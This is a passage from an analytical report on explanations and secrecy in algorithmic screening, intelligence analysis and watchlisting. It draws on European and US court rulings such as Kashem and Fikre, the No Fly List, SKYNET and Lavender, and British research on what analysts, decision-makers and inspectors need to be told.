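A passenger who hasn't yet sued is thus entitled to a global explanation, in general terms. The passenger can learn the particular criteria only by suing, and even then the exception for state security could keep them secret in the cases that matter most to an intelligence service. American courts have faced the same difficulty with secret evidence about watch lists.

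The reviewer, too, needs to know why the software flagged a passenger. A unit must not pass on a match unless the review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the review and the software disagree, the authorities must, where applicable, prefer the review. They can't do that sensibly if the reviewer sees only the flag and not the reasons for it.

### Germany: explanations for people who never find out

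The right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know that software has analysed their data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) dealt with this problem in a case about police databases. Police in the German state of Hesse used Palantir's Gotham software, under the name hessenDATA, in around 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it. The court found both laws unconstitutional to the extent that they let police analyse data to prevent future crimes without a sufficiently identifiable danger.

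The court allowed police to use self-learning artificial intelligence systems only with special procedural safeguards, because such systems can drift from what people programmed and their results can become hard to check. A legislature that wants to permit analysis before there is any identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The court cited the Luxembourg judgment on this point, but it also warned that a fixed program can be too complex for its users or the people affected to scrutinise.

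The people affected seldom learn of an analysis, so they rarely bring the lawsuits through which judges would normally refine the rules. The court relies on publicity and oversight instead. Where the legislature leaves detailed rules to the authorities, they must reliably document the general criteria for using the software and publish them. Officers must also justify in writing, in each case, why they are analysing particular datasets. A data protection officer can then check the practice without waiting for a complaint.

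The ruling concerned the police, but Germany's data protection authorities extended its lessons to the intelligence services in a joint resolution, the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023). GFF, the civil liberties organisation behind the case, lists two more complaints, against laws in Bavaria and Hesse, as pending.

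### What counts as an explanation

The most detailed European ruling on what an explanation must contain came from a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. A mobile operator in Austria turned a customer down because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good.

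In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, which must set out the procedure and principles "actually applied". In effect, the explanation must be faithful. A plausible account saying that the factors were weighted equally would not be enough if the score was produced in some other way.

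The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

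The judgment doesn't bind a Passenger Information Unit directly, since the GDPR excludes police work against crime and activities outside EU law. A separate directive covers the police, and its article on access to personal data contains no right to information about the logic involved. The court's method would still suit a black-box model that an intelligence service has bought from a supplier, because a judge could examine the model without publishing it. A counterfactual explanation would be less suitable, because a statement such as "We would not have flagged you if you had paid by card" would be clear to an innocent passenger but would also show a smuggler how to avoid being flagged.

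### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a further right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on output from certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it also covers cases in which an official makes the final decision.

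Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules on these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft of the postponement covered the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. On a literal reading, the right began in August 2026, but an organisation could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

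Passengers may gain little from it in any case, because the act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, and the 2022 judgment limits the screening units to preset criteria of that sort.

The larger gap for intelligence work is Article 2, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The launcher detector is therefore outside the act. If an intelligence service shared a system with the police for criminal investigations, the act would cover that use.

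### Reasons, or evidence and a fresh decision

One could object that this attention to the model's logic is misplaced, because people want a correct decision and a competent official can reach one by ignoring the software and looking at the facts. Yusuf Haddad, the invented traveller whose record a service had merged with his uncle's, doesn't need to know how the matcher weighs surnames. Once he knows that the authorities think he is the man on the watch list, his passport and date of birth settle the question. El-Masri's experience supports this view, since an examination of his passport undermined the case for holding him.

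The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its output, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the output is right by some outside standard. A border officer who detains someone owes a justification. The software's reasons don't matter if the officer has independent evidence, and describing them accurately won't supply that evidence if the officer has none. Keeping the reasons secret also protects sources and methods.

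This works for a database match because the match is a factual claim that the person can disprove. But the facts behind a match with preset criteria can be true and still have an innocent explanation. Suppose a woman books a flight the night before, pays cash and takes an odd route with almost no luggage, because her father has died, her bank card has expired and the direct flight was full. She can't explain this unless somebody tells her which facts looked suspicious, and a fresh reviewer who has only the booking will find the same pattern again. She may also face the same suspicion on her next trip.

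Discrimination is even harder to contest on the evidence of one case. If the criteria flag 20 of every 1,000 passengers from one ethnic group and 5 of every 1,000 others, and reviewers clear every innocent person, each final decision is right, but innocent members of the first group have been scrutinised four times as often. Statistics could reveal this without an explanation of why the model flagged anyone, but someone would have to collect them. The directive forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, so the unit can't calculate the rates from its own records. An overseer who can read the criteria may notice that they single out certain routes or travel agencies for no good reason.

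The experiments on overreliance also cast doubt on how fresh a new decision can be when the reviewer has already seen the flag.

A passenger mistaken for someone else can often correct the error with evidence and a new decision. To contest a match with a pattern, a passenger needs to know the reasons for it, at least in outline. Challenging the pattern itself requires the criteria, which usually only a judge or an inspector can obtain.

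### When the person cannot object beforehand

These protections don't help the target of a military strike. Warning the target would defeat the operation, so nobody asks the driver whether the vehicle is a timber lorry. A hearing afterwards may bring compensation or punishment but can't reverse a death. Any objection has to come beforehand, from an analyst or lawyer inside the system who has the time and information to argue the target's case. That reviewer therefore has a stronger claim to know the reasons for the model's judgment than a reviewer in passenger screening, where the traveller can correct some mistakes in person.

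SKYNET was a US National Security Agency project that scored people in Pakistan by their phone records. In 2015 The Intercept published slides, dated 2012, describing a machine-learning model that was trained on a handful of known al-Qaeda couriers and then looked for others among the users of about 55 million phones. In one test, the model missed half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people, which would mean about 99,000 false alarms across 55 million phones. One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. Whether the scores ever led to a strike remains disputed. Ars Technica suggested in 2016 that the program might have contributed to thousands of innocent deaths, and critics replied that the slides contain no evidence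 of this. Zaidan sued the US government, but a judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not plausibly shown that he was on a kill list.

The evidence on Lavender, an Israeli system, comes mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call for an investigation published in April 2024. They said that it rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to them, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten was a mistake, yet some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence,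 not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. There is no public record of individual decisions that would settle whether the software scored people or how much checking followed.

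## The US No Fly List: explaining without revealing secrets

Unlike the targets of a strike, people on the US No Fly List can challenge their listing, and they sometimes win. But much of the evidence against them is secret, and American courts have spent two decades working out how much of it the government must disclose.

### How people get on the list

The No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. It is a small part of the government's main terrorist watchlist, which included more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*.

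*Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the procedure. An agency nominates someone and summarises the intelligence against them. The Terrorist Screening Center, run by the FBI, decides whether to list them, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces the list at airports. The center needs "reasonable suspicion" that the person poses a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or an American government facility abroad, or of any violent terrorist act they are capable of carrying out. Nominators must rely on intelligence they can put into words, not on hunches.

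This is a low standard. The plaintiffs in *Kashem* pointed out that officials may list someone they think is probably harmless. If officials listed a group of ten people that included one real threat, nine harmless people would be unable to fly, and under ICD 203 an analyst would call it "very unlikely" that any particular member was a threat. Fisher acknowledged that the government had found no earlier case in which reasonable suspicion justified such a serious restriction. The court accepted the standard anyway, partly because Congress had told the TSA to stop passengers who "may be" a threat.

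The government describes putting someone on the list as a prediction. In its *Redacted Public Brief for Appellees* (2018), it argued that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, does not forbid "predictive judgments". Two experts for the plaintiffs said they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorism. The court held that such a prediction is not unlawfully vague just because nobody has set out the factors behind it.

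People make these predictions. The procedure that Fisher describes gives machine-learning models no role in nominating people or deciding whom to list. Software does match passengers' details against the list, and a model may have ranked an intercept or linked two records that a nominator later read. The public could not tell from the published procedure whether a model had done so.

If a nominator relied on a model, the requirement to put the intelligence into words would raise the question of whether a score and a good test record are reason enough, as ICD 203's standard on argument does. The court accepted predictions that nobody can reduce to a formula, but it also relied on the need for "articulable, concrete intelligence", and a reviewer can't learn from a score alone what the person did.

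### Ibrahim and Latif: errors and silence

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the No Fly List. She sued a year later, and the government fought disclosure for years. The FBI agent who had nominated her learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. He was supposed to tick the lists on which she did not belong, but had filled in the form the opposite way. Officials conceded that she was not a threat, and in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records.

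The form did recommend listing Ibrahim, so an accurate account of it would not have cleared her. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the form with what the agent had meant. Alsup also warned that a wrong entry can spread through the government's linked databases like a bad credit report, so correcting the first list may not be enough.

The case that became *Kashem* began in 2010 as *Latif v. Holder*, when ten people sued after they were unable to board flights. Travellers could already complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but the department neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list, and gave no reasons. In 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled that this violated due process, because the plaintiffs could not answer an accusation without knowing what it was.

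The government then told several plaintiffs that they were not on the list, and in 2015 it revised the procedure. A listed traveller who complains after being refused boarding now receives a letter confirming the listing. On request, the department sends a second letter that names the criterion for the listing and may summarise the evidence, as far as secrecy allows. The traveller can reply, the screening center makes a recommendation, and the head of the TSA decides. The traveller can then go to court.

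### Kashem: a right to reasons, with exceptions

The four remaining plaintiffs, all American citizens, received very different explanations. In one letter, the government alleged that the recipient had admitted receiving weapons training at a camp in Somalia. He could try to show that he was somewhere else, or that he had never made the admission. In another letter, the government wrote only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of the recipient's travel to Yemen in 2010. He could explain his trip, but he had to guess which part of it worried the government. The plaintiffs deny being a threat, and the courts have not decided whether any of the allegations are true.

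All four contested the reasons, though none submitted evidence, and the TSA kept them on the list. They asked the courts for the full reasons, the original evidence and a live hearing.

Fisher's opinion gives listed people a fairly strong right to an explanation in principle. They are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and to the underlying evidence, including any that favours them. The government may withhold a classified reason only if two conditions hold:

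- Disclosing it would truly affect national security.
- No reasonable substitute is possible, such as an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with a security clearance.

A court should also make the government identify what it has withheld, and explain why it could not use a less drastic measure.

The plaintiffs still lost. After reading the secret filings, the judges concluded that the government had either met these requirements or made errors that did not affect the result. They noted that the government had generally disclosed its reasons and had not withheld the "sole or predominant" one. That is hard to reconcile with the letter about Yemen, although the judges held that in this man's case even a summary of the evidence would have revealed too much.

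A weakness of the judges' method is that they never heard the plaintiffs' response to the undisclosed evidence before deciding that more disclosure would not have helped them. Phone records, for example, can look conclusive until the person concerned explains that someone else was using the phone. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs, also objects on its page *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* that they had no live hearing at which to establish their credibility or question witnesses.

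### Fikre: a promise without a reason

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, went to Sudan on business in 2009. His complaint, as summarised in the Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), alleged that two FBI agents at the US embassy told him he could not fly home because he was on the No Fly List, and offered to remove him if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016, during the case, and argued that this ended the dispute. It also promised not to relist him based on "currently available information".

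The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. As Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not resume. The government's promise not to relist Fikre covered only what it already knew. According to *Two Plaintiffs Win Border Battles as Court Emphasizes When It Has Jurisdiction*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the appeals court had reasoned that because the government had never disclosed what Fikre did to get on the list, it could not show that it wouldn't relist him for doing the same thing again.

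The ruling does not entitle Fikre to the reasons. The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reported that the government had warned such lawsuits could force it to disclose classified information, and that the court did not accept this as a ground for ending the case at the outset. But Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward* reported that two justices, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, did not read the decision as requiring such disclosure "as a matter of course". If the government stays silent about its reasons, it can no longer end a case simply by removing the person from the list.

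In August 2025, a second federal appeals court cited the decision when it revived a former airman's claim, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

A service that used a model would have the same difficulty the government had with Fikre. It could delete a false match, but unless it knew what had caused the match, it could not promise the next version of the model wouldn't repeat it.

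### Who can see the secret reasons

The American cases and foreign practice offer several ways to examine reasons that the government will not publish.

| Method | Who sees the reasons | What the person can rebut |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The person, in outline | Any fact in the summary, such as a trip or a date of birth |
| The person's own lawyer, with a clearance | The lawyer, under a court order | Weak sources and faulty reasoning, plus facts the lawyer already knows from the client |
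| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer appointed for the secret part of the case | Weak sources and faulty reasoning, usually with less knowledge of the person |
| Private review by a judge | The judge | Nothing directly, because nobody argues the person's side |
| Independent inspector | The inspector, across many cases | Nothing directly, but the inspector may find errors and patterns |

A summary is most useful in cases of mistaken identity, where the real suspect's date of birth may be enough to clear someone. It is much less useful when the facts are right but the government has drawn the wrong inference from them.

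A cleared lawyer can challenge that inference, for example by noticing that two reports came from the same informant, but usually can't ask the client about the secret material. Special advocates, whom Britain and Canada use in some security cases, work under similar restrictions. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate could not be useful unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. This is a strong argument for combining an advocate with a summary, but Fisher found no general rule requiring the US government to provide both. The opinion also cites an earlier case in which disclosure to a small number of lawyers led to a leak of military secrets.

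American law already provides for something like a special advocate. In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which can use secret evidence to deport suspected terrorists. If a permanent resident cannot safely receive an adequate summary of that evidence, a lawyer with special clearance may challenge it in private. The court heard no cases until recently, and its first closed in 2026, according to *The Latest from the Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (Dawgert and Vladeck, 2026).

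A judge who reads the file alone can order the government to justify its secrecy, as Judge Brown did. But the judge depends on the government's account and may not know what is missing. In Ibrahim's case, the agent's mistake came out only through questions from opposing lawyers.

An inspector can compare thousands of nominations and find a badly designed form before anyone sues, but full access to secrets is of little use if the inspector is not independent or has too few people to examine them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members can see classified data, released a report on the watchlists on 23 January 2025. LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the administration moved to remove the two of them from the board four days later. Edward Felten is a computer scientist, which is useful experience for inspecting a model. By April 2026 the board had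 a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### Partial explanations of a model

Suppose a model scored travellers for risk and officials put anyone above 0.50 on the list, although no such system is publicly known. One traveller scores 0.91, up from the 0.10 that the model gives without any of the traveller's details. Shapley values attribute 0.30 of the increase to a trip, 0.45 to intercepted phone calls and 0.06 to a cash payment. The calls are secret, so the officials disclose only the trip.

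The traveller proves that the trip was for a funeral. If the officials disregard the trip, and the cues don't interact, the score falls to 0.61 and the listing stands. But a cousin had borrowed the phone and made the calls. Without the calls, the score would be 0.46, below the threshold. The traveller has rebutted the only reason in the letter but is still on the list because of an error nobody mentioned.

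A judge could use the Shapley values to check whether officials have withheld the predominant reason for a nomination. Here they have, because the withheld calls account for 0.45 of the total rise of 0.81 in the score, or 56 per cent. With a human nominator, a judge can only estimate how much each reason mattered. But Shapley values depend on the chosen baseline, so the judge should also ask for the model's score without the calls.

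### What an explanation can give away

Explanations can reveal more about a model than its developers intend. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues found that gradient explanations let people copy a model with orders of magnitude fewer queries than predictions alone. Someone with a good copy could use it to work out, in private, what the original would miss.

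Explanations can also expose the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradient-based explanations could leak significant information about whether a particular record was in the training set. The amount varied considerably between datasets. For a watchlist model, even a correct guess that a person was in the training data could reveal an investigation.

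These results don't justify refusing every explanation. The studies involved people who could obtain many explanations, whereas a traveller receives one or two letters after a long wait. A tool that instantly explained any score to thousands of users would be a much greater risk. Members of a group could still learn more by pooling their letters. ODNI's ICD 505 requires officials to consider "classification by compilation", in which items that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together.

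### When the analyst cannot see the reasons either

Secrecy can also limit an analyst's access to the model. Under ICD 505, officials decide how to classify an AI system and its contents, outputs and processes. They must also judge whether the system could reveal or recreate secret data it has been exposed to. If it could, its outputs by default receive the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of any of that data. Staff may choose different markings where the classification guidance supports them.

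A score can therefore circulate more widely than its explanation. If a model was trained on top-secret intercepts, officials might clear a traveller's score for release at the lower level of secret, but an explanation that quoted the most similar intercepts would remain top secret. An analyst with the lower clearance would see only a number, such as 0.91, although ICD 505 requires that staff be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. The directive's secrecy exception could even prevent the analyst from learning that a model had produced the score.

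A service could reduce this problem by writing explanations at more than one level of detail. The analyst might read that the score depends mainly on communications from a single source, with no supporting travel data. That is enough for the analyst to discount the score or look for a second source, and it doesn't identify the intercept. A colleague with full access could check the short version against the complete one. If the short version would still reveal too much, the colleague should decide whether to use the score, because the analyst cannot judge it.

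### Whether secrecy excuses a missing explanation

Officials have good reasons to withhold some explanations from the people affected. A letter that identified an informant could get the informant killed, and a precise account of the listing criteria could help a real attacker stay off the list. On this view, when someone asks for reasons, it is enough for officials to say that the reasons are secret.

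An explanation must still exist when the reasons are secret, but secrecy can change who receives it. *Kashem* largely supports this view. The government could withhold its reasons from the plaintiffs, but it had to give the judges both those reasons and its grounds for withholding them. The European judgments on passenger data likewise let a judge see information that the passenger may not see.

A judge is a poor substitute for the person concerned, because only the man who went to Yemen knows whom he met there and why. A judge or advocate who hears the explanation in his place can still check whether the government had reasons, but is much less able to check whether those reasons were true. They should therefore test the evidence more rigorously when the person can see less of it.

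With a black-box model, there may be no explanation to give, even in secret. If an official tells a traveller "we cannot say why", the traveller can't tell whether the reason is secret or nobody knows it. A judge with full access can find out by asking the service to state the reasons in a closed hearing and show that they match how the model reached its judgment. In Ibrahim's case, the government's secrecy concealed the fact that the agent had never meant to put her on the No Fly List.

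## What British analysts, decision-makers and overseers ask to be told

Courts decide what an intelligence service must tell the people it acts against, but the service has more freedom over what it tells its own analysts and customers about a model. British researchers have asked both groups what they need to know.

### Senior officials and an invented classifier

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how analysts should present findings that depend on AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study, which was carried out for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre.

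Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials discussed how to act on results from a fictional but plausible classifier.

All the officials were uncomfortable with results from models that nobody could interpret. They examined these results much more closely than they would other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model. But whatever their expertise, the officials wanted strong assurance of the model's performance and integrity. Neither this assurance nor confirmation from another source would explain why the model had produced a particular result.

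The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. For example, an official might accept that a model had found 500 accounts posting the same false story, but not that it had shown a foreign government was behind them. The officials saw AI findings as a good reason to investigate further, but not as enough alone to justify high-stakes action.

This caution is reasonable because someone can check the accounts one by one but may never find out who was behind them. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, makes a similar distinction between puzzles, whose answers people can check, and mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Models can still be wrong about events, as the launcher detector was in most of its alarms.

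The exercise shows that senior officials have these concerns, but not how common the concerns are. If the 16 had been a random sample and had answered independently, one could be 95 per cent confident that at least 83 per cent of all such officials felt the same discomfort. But they sat in one room, where those with technical expertise led the discussion and the others could not join in parts of it. One admitted, "I know so little about AI". Hughes and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The officials were also not making a real decision, and they might accept weaker evidence in an emergency.

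### A plain judgment, with details on request

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers. The report itself should give a judgment that any reader can understand. One participant thought a report had gone wrong if reading it took any skill. Readers who want more could ask for a technical annex on the system's performance and limitations. Before an important decision, they could also attend a short expert briefing.

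The analyst would simplify the technical information in steps to reach a plain judgment. They would start with figures such as error rates at different thresholds, and with records of where the training data came from. They would condense these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help the analyst choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, Britain's counterpart to the fixed terms in ICD 203, and write a separate statement of analytical confidence.

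Some information is lost at each step. Suppose two launcher detectors are each right on 64 of every 100 flags. One does equally well in all weather, while the other is right on 60 of 70 flags in clear weather but only 4 of 30 in snow. An official who sees a single rating for the second detector can't tell that a flag in snow has only a 13 per cent chance of being right. The analyst should therefore choose the figures that match the conditions in the image before condensing them into a rating.

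A layered report also relies on readers to ask for the details. The officials who knew least about AI participated least in the exercise, so the readers who most need an expert's help may be the least likely to ask for it. The proposed annex covers how well the system works, so it would not explain why the classifier had flagged a particular account.

Participants generally agreed that most finished reports need only mention that analysts used AI. Hughes and colleagues think even this could be unnecessary where AI played only a minor part. One interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. The researchers left it to future official guidance to set the threshold for telling readers about AI use.

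Hughes and colleagues proposed two assurance checks. A central accreditation programme would confirm that a model met minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its biases had been recorded. Each organisation would then use an accredited process to decide whether the model suited a particular problem. This division makes sense because a model that passes general tests may still fail at a new task. When they wrote, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. It is unclear how far the government has since adopted the accreditation scheme or the recommended guidance and training.

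### What analysts need

An earlier CETaS study, from 2022, looked at analysts who work with machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study concluded that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics, and that analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies each need different explanations. The researchers also wanted analysts to help test models and their interfaces, with data scientists available to support them.

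In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues asked six experienced analysts in Defence Intelligence to describe a memorable task from start to finish. Four described recording their judgments and caveats and keeping an audit trail back to the source reports. The other two may do the same but not have mentioned it. Even if all six had answered a direct question, four out of six would be consistent with anything from about 22 to 96 per cent of analysts keeping such a trail.

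The interviews are more useful for showing which working practices an explanation has to fit. A highlighted passage in a transcript fits an audit trail because it gives colleagues something to check, unlike a score of 0.92. Similarly, an official told Hughes and colleagues that language models must cite their sources accurately so that analysts can verify the information.

The people Dstl consulted wanted to know whether they needed AI at all, how to tell if it was any good, and how to prevent bias. Like the senior officials, they asked mainly about the system as a whole. Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like babysitting a "narrow-minded genius".

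Dstl also tried to measure whether AI helped analysts, but found experiments less useful than it had hoped. Few military staff are free to take part, so there may be too little data for statistically significant results. Researchers can also rarely know what would have happened if people had decided differently. Interviews are easier to arrange, but they show what analysts want rather than what improves their work.

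CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, from a British centre for research on security threats, treats explanation as a way for two parties to reach common ground. They have to agree on which features matter and why. CREST describes three levels of relevance, which could apply to the launcher as follows:

- **Cluster:** long vehicles, launch tubes and cleared ground often appear together.
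- **Belief:** they appear together because crews need open ground to raise and fire a missile.
- **Policy:** the belief justifies asking for another satellite pass before reporting a launcher.

A heat map might highlight the features in the cluster, but the analyst would have to supply the belief and the policy. CREST recommends that explanations include relevant causes and features, suit the audience, involve the person receiving them and, where necessary, help that person act. These recommendations are the researchers' proposals rather than analysts' requests. Causes are the hardest of these for a model to provide, because an attribution shows what raised a score but not why a vehicle is on a forest road.

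### What the Commissioner's inspectors ask

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of surveillance and other covert powers by about 600 British public authorities, including the intelligence agencies. IPCO (2025) set out what it wants to learn about AI during inspections, mainly whether AI lets authorities investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on privacy.

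Suppose analysts searching by hand pick out 100 people, of whom 50 prove to be of real interest. A model then picks out 1,000, of whom 200 do. The service has found four times as many people of interest, but it has also investigated 800 who were not, compared with 50 before.

IPCO is interested only in AI that authorities use in connection with investigatory powers (IPCO newsletter, 2025). That would include a model that sorts intercepted calls, but probably not one that detects launchers in satellite images of a foreign army.

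IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel asks more detailed questions in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which builds on Janjeva, Calder and Oswald's (2023) framework for assessing privacy intrusion. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, chaired the panel when Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* described it as a group of six.

| Subject | What the panel suggests asking |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Why does AI suit the task better than fixed rules, and why should the past predict the future? |
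| Data | Where do the data come from, could the service use less, and do they expose some communities to more intrusion? |
| Errors | What harm do false positives and false negatives cause, and was the testing statistically adequate? |
| Changes | How often must staff retrain and retest the model, and who may alter its settings? |
| Results | How far are results understandable and actionable, and do they arrive too fast for people to inspect? |
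| Use | Who receives the results, what training do they have, and do the results feed another model? |

The panel stresses that its aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. The panel comes closest to asking for an explanation when it asks whether results are understandable, but it does not say who should understand them, and it does not ask for reasons in individual cases. It also asks whether the processes will "hold up to evidential scrutiny", which a service could hardly show without a log that makes the model's results traceable.

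IPCO's inspectors now use a framework to identify which uses of AI fall within their oversight, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but its 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million is about 4 per cent lower than the previous year's. IPCO warns that further cuts could lead to fewer or less thorough inspections. Inspectors may not have time to examine a model's data and test results.

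Inspectors also depend on authorities to hand over documents. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner access to some documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The Commissioner challenged the decision and obtained the documents in September 2024.

### Where these needs conflict

Decision-makers want corroboration, but analysts have little time to provide it. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI results by hand could use up the time that AI saves. Britain's analytical standards, which reflect the lessons of inquiries into the Iraq war, require analysis to be both auditable and comprehensive. Analysis that relies on a black box is hard to audit, but when there is too much material for analysts to read, comprehensive analysis may be impossible without AI.

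Checking a model can also intrude on privacy. In the earlier example of document sorting, checking what the model had missed meant reading about 2,850 low-scoring documents. If the documents are private conversations, most of the people in them have probably done nothing wrong. The Technology Advisory Panel recognises this trade-off and suggests asking whether more intrusion during testing could reduce intrusion later. If the check led to improvements that stopped analysts from opening 100 irrelevant conversations a day, the reduction would offset the extra reading in 29 days, though the people whose conversations the analyst read during the test might not be the ones who benefited.

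Privacy is a reason to delete data early, but an inspector may need the data to reconstruct a decision a year later. A service could keep full records only for results that led to a report or a warrant. The inspector could then examine what the model had flagged, but not what it had wrongly failed to flag.

Analysts' immediate needs can conflict with their longer-term ones. Software that extracts names and places from routine reports saves analysts reading time, but Hepenstal and colleagues point out that analysts learn what is normal by reading those reports. Without that knowledge, they would be less able to notice when the software missed something.

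All three groups have an interest in what an application for a surveillance warrant should disclose about a model, but Hughes and colleagues excluded warrants from their study. In Britain, a minister usually signs an intelligence agency's warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The minister might be satisfied with a plain judgment, but the commissioner also needs to know how often the model is right and what other evidence there is. With the model that picked out 1,000 people, a flag alone would mean only a one-in-five chance that the person was of real interest. The commissioner could not learn this from a statement that analysts had used AI.
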